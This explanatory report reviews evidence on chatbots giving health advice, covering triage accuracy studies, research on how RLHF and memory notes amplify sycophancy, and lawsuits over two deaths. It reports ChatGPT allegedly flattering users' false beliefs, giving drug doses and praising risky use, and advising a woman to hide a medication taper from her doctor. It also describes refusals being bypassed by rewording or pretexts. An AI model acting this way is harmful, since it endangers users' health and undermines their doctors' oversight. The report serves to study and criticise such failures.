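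The asthma attack without measurements remained a problem in every format. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers. But a doctor who reviewed some of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient needed emergency care, so most of the original study's misses depend on a disputed judgment. The original study is decent evidence that ChatGPT Health underestimated one kind of asthma attack in January 2026, but it provides little evidence of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

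Tests of other models suggest that misses are less common but still occur. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The questions differed from the Mount Sinai ones, so the lower rates don't prove that the models improved. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89 percent of the time and generally recognized emergencies. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

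A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify the emergencies it misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) put 112 psychiatric cases to each chatbot and asked it to rate its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time, but they also did so for 95.6 percent of all answers.

### Information lost between person and model

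All these tests give the model a complete account of the illness, which a worried person may not provide. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined facing up to two of ten medical scenarios at home. For each, they chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used chatbots, one built on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

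On their own, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average, but people who used them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group did better, naming one a little under half the time. All four groups were about equally accurate in choosing what action to take, with 43 percent correct overall. The trial therefore gives no sign that these chatbots led people to better or worse decisions about care than their usual sources did.

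Bean and colleagues used the conversations to trace where the relevant condition dropped out:

| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information when they described their symptoms to the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the important symptoms. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more later, sometimes because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the answer covered. A doctor would normally take a history to fill such gaps.

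More information was lost when the chatbots replied to participants. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

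The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to get emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3 percent of the time on average, so better communication would not have prevented all the errors.

People in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. False reassurance from a chatbot can therefore reinforce a mistake people already tend to make. This tendency matters when judging cases like Tierney's, since he partly blamed his delay on a male belief that he didn't need a doctor.

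The participants were not ill, and newer models may ask better questions than the ones in the trial, though Winters used GPT-4o. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this trial and the Mount Sinai study, Ranji expects models to keep improving but argues that the real test is actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

### Evidence that chatbots help

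Chatbots' written health answers have improved quickly. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, with criteria written by doctors for what a good answer should include or avoid. A language model grades each answer by awarding points for meeting the criteria. In OpenAI's paper on the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 percent, GPT-4o 32 percent and the later o3 60 percent. Tech Justice Law refers to a newer model that still scored below 70 percent on realistic conversations in August 2025, apparently on the same test. These scores are shares of the available points, so 60 percent does not mean that 40 percent of answers were dangerous.

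HealthBench is more relevant here than a medical exam because it covers emergency referrals, but it doesn't involve patients making decisions. Bean and colleagues found that a model's test scores poorly predicted how well people did when using it. On some topics, a model scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than real participants.

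Correct answers can improve people's decisions, as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Evidence from actual care is harder to apply to chatbots because much of it concerns other software. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review that was not limited to chatbots, found under-triage rates of 2 to 17.2 percent and no reports of serious harm from the tools. One study in the review reported that patients reached appropriate care sooner during a surge of COVID-19, but also that 53 percent of those the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Even an urgent warning may not get someone to a hospital.

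Chatbot warnings have also proved correct in individual cases, such as when ChatGPT linked the sudden vision loss of the mother in Indonesia to dangerously high blood pressure. Ask Dr. Nandi, a health website, describes another case, involving a woman named Marly. After her doctor found her routine blood tests normal, she entered her symptoms into ChatGPT, which suggested blood cancer. She and her friends dismissed the idea. Almost a year later, after she developed chest pain and fatigue, scans showed a large mass on her left lung, and a biopsy confirmed Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer.

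Tierney lost time by believing ChatGPT, and Marly may have lost more by trusting normal blood tests over its warning. Both cases are hard to judge because they are personal accounts without published chat logs, and neither shows whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the patient's treatment.

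## Why chatbots agree with their users

ChatGPT's alleged praise of Scott Winters for staying at home was sycophancy, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily have prevented it. Sycophancy often increases when developers tune a model on human ratings, and it can increase further as a chatbot collects information about its user.

### How a mild preference becomes strong agreement

Researchers suspected early on that chatbots agree with users because of the ratings used to train them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), by Mrinank Sharma and others, examined ratings that Anthropic had collected. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to do well on predicted ratings sometimes made it less truthful.

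Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model on ratings, can amplify a small bias in those ratings. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my flu, won't they?" The model might agree, or it might explain that flu is caused by a virus and antibiotics don't work on viruses. To use invented numbers, say the model agrees 30 percent of the time before tuning, and 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, perhaps because they find it more encouraging or share the misconception.

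The model that predicts ratings, called the *reward model*, gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard method, the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{agreeing answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}})}}$$

Scores of 1.4 for agreeing and 1.0 for correcting would fit these ratings, because a difference of 0.4 gives 60 percent.

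Tuning favors the higher score but keeps the chatbot fairly close to its original behavior. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how hard the training pushes. The odds of agreeing with the user become

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times e^{0.4\beta}$$

| Training pressure β | Chance of the agreeing answer |
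|---|---|
| 0 (before tuning) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

If 60 percent of raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's error, strong enough training produces a chatbot that almost always confirms the error. If 60 percent had preferred the correction instead, a chatbot trained with a β of 5 would have agreed with the error less than 6 percent of the time.

The effect of tuning also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. If it had agreed only once in 1,000 times, a β of 5 would still leave it agreeing less than 1 percent of the time. High confidence in the facts therefore protects a model fairly well against sycophancy. Sycophancy should be a bigger problem on thinly documented subjects, where the model's confidence was low to begin with.

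Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they used the models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement with the error more common on those questions, and less common on the others, where corrections scored higher.

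They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the flu example, a penalty of 0.4 would bring the agreeing answer back to 30 percent. Such agreement is hard to detect reliably during training because users often imply a belief without stating it.

### How much raters favor agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong the bias is in three large collections of ratings. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The last column below is calculated from the others.

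| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (public users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 60 percent in the flu example is therefore realistic for two of the collections. But much of the preference was harmless, because raters often favored agreement with users who were right. When the user made a false claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters still favored the more agreeable answer, by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

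Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. That fairly describes the ratings, but the researchers did not train a model on those ratings, and the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* requires only a modest bias on some questions.

Chatbots can still learn to agree inappropriately when developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write criteria for "social harmony", it produced one that rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", though the request had not mentioned sycophancy. They then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent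 of tests on average, compared with 36.9 percent when the criteria favored the opposite values. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can cause sycophancy, but it does not establish how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

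OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users' feedback can favor agreeable answers.

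People who press a thumbs-up button are usually rating an answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from someone else, because people who hold a misconception tend to like answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, but it fits OpenAI's explanation.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

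OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI described its fuller explanation as an early assessment. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unproven cause. The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which may still have been sycophantic. ChatGPT's alleged answers about Winters's dizzy spells came from GPT-4o after the rollback. OpenAI has since retired that model.

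### What agreement does to people

Some of the best evidence of how agreement affects people comes from experiments on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compares 11 models with humans, using 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. It reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

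That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. Humans endorsed the user's action in 39 percent of the advice cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. For the Reddit test, the researchers chose only posts where humans had not endorsed the writer, so the human rate was zero. The models endorsed the writer in 51 percent of those posts. They also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

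These percentages count only answers that explicitly endorsed or criticized the user. A typical model gave about 1,430 such answers out of 6,560 about harmful acts, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of the total, which is less alarming than 47 percent but still too many.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them wrong but GPT-4o had taken their side. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticize their actions. The table compares people who got endorsement with people who got criticism.

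| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

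People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted their source 6 to 9 percent more when they knew it was an AI, and were about 13 percent more willing to return with similar questions. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why people felt less need to apologize.

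In the second experiment, participants who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who were told it came from an AI. Yet the endorsement changed both groups' views of the dispute by about the same amount.

The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the results can't separate the harm done by endorsement from the good done by criticism. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation about a fairly ordinary conflict. They make it plausible that a chatbot could strengthen someone's decision to avoid a hospital, but they didn't test that, and refusing to apologize is very different from violence.

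### Earlier messages and stored memories

A chatbot's software normally sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, so what the user has already written affects the next answer. Many chatbots also store notes about the user and add them to later conversations.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave several models either those conversations or a short profile based on them, and asked for advice about Reddit disputes. The profile increased agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The newer GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

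Conversation length alone does not seem to make chatbots agree more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A long conversation about math, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by around 2, even when that conversation came from a different person. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

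In the same tests, the models were less likely to correct the users who most needed it. With no added information, they agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from those who seemed open to it.

Stored notes can carry a false belief into a new conversation without the correction that followed it. Suppose a user claims that raw milk is safer than pasteurized milk and the chatbot explains why that is wrong. The software might save only "believes raw milk is safer". Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems using simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own and measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

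| Information about the user | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The effect was small on factual questions but much larger on moral ones, even though the researchers had chosen moral questions with broad agreement about the right answer. Notes from a conversation had a larger effect than the full conversation, which Bensal and colleagues attribute mostly to the step that reduces the conversation to a few statements by the user.

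With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user's moral misconception in the earlier conversation (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent). It fell to 6.9 percent when the user admitted the mistake. Notes that recorded a correct user belief could also help, leading models to fix 72 to 87 percent of their wrong answers to the moral questions.

These systems are add-ons for software developers, and ChatGPT's built-in memory may work differently. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

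### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, the month that Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in a long conversation. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. A company's short tests could therefore look good even if the people who used its chatbot for hours a day received much less protection.

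The same post mentions a different weakness that can appear even in a short conversation. A user who has not slept for two nights might enthusiastically say they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and could subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable even in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that further work had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. A rate above 95 percent can't rise by 50 percent, so the later tests must have been harder or measured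 something else. The announcement gives no starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the newer model still fails.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. It used an automatic classifier to pick out, from about 639,000 conversations with different users, those in which people wanted personal guidance. Another classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). Winters used a different company's chatbot, but his conversations mixed religion with medical advice, so the high rate for spirituality is relevant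 to cases like his.

Anthropic used its findings to train later models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the measurements at least involve real users.

Models from different companies vary widely in how often they agree inappropriately with users. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which included several models from late 2025 and early 2026, the rate ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent without a user profile. Adding a profile raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini.

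A good result on one test may not carry over to another. When Bensal and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the full earlier conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 1.6 percent of the moral questions. When they gave it notes from Mem0, a memory tool, it switched on 40.2 percent.

### The argument for warmth

Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, and a chatbot that disputed everything would be useless. Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot unpleasant. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A frightened person who gets a lecture may stop describing their symptoms.

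Chatbots that contradict users can also drive them away. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were less willing to return to the critical chatbot, and a user who leaves may find a more agreeable one. The Decoder describes this as a dilemma for OpenAI, because many users are drawn to humanlike conversations that can be risky for people in crisis.

This is a good argument for a kind tone, but a weaker one for agreeing with false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and endorsement separately in their first experiment. Endorsement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, humanlike style did not significantly change either. A chatbot could therefore, in principle, be friendly while telling someone to go to the hospital. That combination may be hard to achieve, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that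 training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Criticism also helped in these experiments, because the people who received it apologized more often. But study participants have a reason to stay until the end, while an angry or frightened user at home can close the app. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would use the chatbot again but did not track whether they did.

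## Drug use and medication changes guided by a chatbot

Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan each used ChatGPT for about two years before they died. Nelson wanted to get high without overdosing, and Wan wanted to stop taking a drug that she thought was affecting her speech. Both families have sued OpenAI and blame GPT-4o, the model that received a sycophantic update in April 2025. No court has ruled on either claim.

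### Sam Nelson's questions about drugs

Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died at home in San Jose on May 31, 2025, aged 19. The fullest report on his conversations is SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), which appeared four months before the lawsuit. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave SFGATE 18 months of chat logs. The article includes details that don't help the family's case, such as Nelson's attempts to get around refusals. But the article and the complaint draw on the same ChatGPT account, so they aren't independent evidence.

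In November 2023, Nelson asked how much kratom, a plant-based painkiller widely sold in American shops, would give him a strong high. He said he didn't want to overdose and could find little information. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and referred him to a health professional. "Hopefully I don't overdose then," he replied, and closed the tab.

By February 2025, he could get past a refusal by changing a few words. He asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax, a prescription sedative, with cannabis, and ChatGPT firmly said no. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific instructions, including how much to take. In other conversations, he presented his questions as theoretical or ordered the chatbot not to dodge them.

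The answers also became more enthusiastic. During one long session about cough medicine, ChatGPT offered Nelson doses based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and later a playlist. Nearly ten hours after taking the drug, he wrote that he might take more next time. ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts" and added, "You're doing this right."

On May 17, two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that he had taken an enormous amount of Xanax. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and rightly urged him to get help, but its answers became more accommodating over the next ten hours. After apparently mixing kratom and Xanax, Nelson asked whether the combination could blur his vision, and told ChatGPT to leave out the dangers because "I don't want to worry". ChatGPT said the drugs might be depressing his nervous system, but called the feeling normal and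 said it would wear off.

It did wear off, but Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that blurred vision could have been a sign that Nelson's nervous system was starting to shut down. Smolin would have told Nelson that the worry was justified and that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers.

### The night he died

Nelson had told his mother about his drinking that month, and on May 30 they visited a clinic, which gave him a number to call for a psychiatrist. Shortly after midnight, he asked ChatGPT whether a small amount of Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and that he should take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants "like alcohol". It also gave him a specific amount of Xanax to take and wrote that the drug could "smooth out" the end of the high. It offered more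 help, including with adding a sedating antihistamine, if he still felt sick.

His mother found him that afternoon with blue lips, and paramedics could not revive him. The toxicology report showed a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. All three can slow breathing, and together they probably slowed his until he suffocated.

Nelson's blood alcohol level was 0.125 percent, about one and a half times the usual American limit for driving. SFGATE therefore points out that he did not follow ChatGPT's advice, but the advice relied on someone who was probably drunk to notice its condition and apply it to himself. Smolin said he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to a person using kratom, and he criticized AI for not asking the necessary follow-up questions. Nelson may also have taken 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, which would make it harder to know how much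 the Xanax contributed.

The family's lawyers have made a stronger claim about the lack of warnings than the published excerpts support. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one lawyer says ChatGPT did not offer "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". But according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that describes the complaint in detail, ChatGPT wrote earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives to get a similar effect is "how people stop breathing". Gizmodo also reports that the complaint acknowledges a warning.

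Futurism's *Not a Doctor* gives a narrower version of the allegation, that ChatGPT never told Nelson that kratom and Xanax together could be deadly. This may be correct, but it is more serious that ChatGPT described a danger and then told him how much of the drug to take. ChatGPT also allegedly never advised him to seek medical care that night, although the complaint describes blurred vision and hiccups, which can accompany shallow breathing.

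### The instructions that the complaint blames

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) lists claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents also allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license.

According to PPC Land, the complaint traces the change in ChatGPT's answers to the launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. A screenshot from April 2024 shows the previous model refusing to discuss recreational drugs. The complaint also blames an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The update allegedly instructed the chatbot to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to "try to change anyone's mind" or seem "preachy".

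Such an instruction could explain why ChatGPT became more willing to discuss drugs, but not why it offered encouragement like "You're doing this right," which is an attempt to influence someone. Sycophancy is a better explanation. The complaint also alleges sycophancy, saying that the model quickly reversed its position when Nelson showed even mild displeasure.

The timing isn't conclusive either, because over the same months Nelson found better ways to phrase his questions and built up a long history with the chatbot. GPT-4o first responded with a warning when he asked about cannabis in February 2025, so the new model had not stopped objecting altogether.

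The complaint also alleges that in June 2024 ChatGPT's memory stored a note that Nelson had a serious substance use disorder, and that ChatGPT then used the note to personalize his drug advice. It separately alleges that GPT-4o had a short *context window*, the amount of earlier text a model can take into account, so old warnings dropped out. Both allegations could be true if the notes preserved his interest in drugs but not the warnings. The memory tools that Bensal and colleagues tested lost corrections in a similar way. A doctor who had recorded the same disorder would probably have seen further questions about getting high as a reason to discuss treatment.

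Nelson sent a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 and about 1,400 a month shortly before his death. His parents also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cut months of safety testing to about a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google announcement. Even if this is true, more testing might not have revealed a problem that developed over months of conversation, unless the tests lasted that long or simulated a conversation history of that length.

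OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to improve its responses in sensitive situations. Retiring that version protects current users from it, but does not address the claim that it was unsafe in 2025.

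### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medication

Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy since her youth. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that her medication became less effective around 2021 and she began having seizures almost every day. She mostly stayed home because she was afraid of having one in public. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it that she saw it "as a friend". By 2025, she and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week. Wan wrote in Chinese, so the English quotations are translations.

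Some of those messages concerned an antidepressant she wanted to reduce. When she asked whether they could cut the pills "without telling the doctor", ChatGPT reportedly answered "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and said some doctors tacitly permit it. Several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard of the term. The term sounds like an established procedure, which could make hiding a change from a doctor seem normal.

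In late 2025, Amazon told Wan it was eliminating her job. She thought lamotrigine, her epilepsy drug, was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint alleges that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none within weeks. Before an appointment on January 29, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level and might have alerted her doctor, and ChatGPT praised the decision.

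WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Wan asked ChatGPT about her concerns with the reduction at least 158 times. If all those questions came after the plan began, she was asking five or six times a day. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She had seizures and other symptoms as she cut the dose, and ChatGPT allegedly described them as part of recovery. The complaint says ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

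Lamotrigine reduces seizures by making nerve cells less likely to fire together in uncontrolled bursts. It doesn't cure epilepsy, so seizures can return or become more frequent when someone stops taking it. The drug's American label warns against stopping abruptly for this reason. A doctor would normally reconsider the withdrawal if new seizures occurred, but ChatGPT's alleged explanation gave Wan a reason to continue it.

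She died on or about February 12, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. The risk is higher in people whose seizures are poorly controlled.

After Wan's death, a laboratory measured 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per milliliter of her blood, compared with a usual range of 3 to 14. This is strong evidence that she had greatly reduced or stopped the drug, but weaker evidence that doing so killed her, because she had a history of frequent seizures and this kind of death also occurs in people who take their medication. The plan's total length exceeded the minimum on the label, so it was not obviously wrong. But that minimum is not safe for everyone, and a doctor might have decided that she shouldn't stop at all.

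OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and again said that the version involved was no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, about a day after Wan died. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents, like Nelson's, accuse ChatGPT of effectively practicing medicine without a license.

In a third suit, over mental health treatment, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he says he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting the chatbot. The timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT made him ill, because people often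 look for advice when they are already getting worse.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Euronews' *One in three young adults use AI chatbots for drug and alcohol* (2026) reports on a study that found a third of young adults use chatbots for information about drugs or alcohol. This figure includes harmless questions, so it doesn't show how many young adults get advice on how much to take.

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about alcohol and drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by claiming the information was for a presentation or a friend. The group then sent each of 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's interface for programmers, and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 answers harmful.

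That figure covers all three subjects, so it is not a failure rate for drug questions. The programmers' interface may also lack some of the consumer app's protections. The group advocates stricter rules, and its head, Imran Ahmed, told SFGATE that ChatGPT's answers on Nelson's last night were "insane". Still, the test shows that a flimsy excuse could get past a refusal, as happened in Nelson's conversations.

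OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the alerts did not. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and discussed cutting herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* that other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert.

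The alert tests Fowler describes did not involve drugs, so they don't show whether a parent would be warned about a child planning to mix them. The alerts would not have helped Nelson in any case, because he was already 18 when he asked about kratom.

### How an answer becomes permission

A doctor who gives a patient a schedule for stopping a drug has normally decided that stopping is a good idea, so the patient can reasonably take the schedule as approval. A chatbot can produce a similar schedule on request without anyone having made that decision. Wan had already chosen the goal of speaking more fluently, and a neat plan for reaching it could look like a medical judgment that the goal was worth the risk of more seizures.

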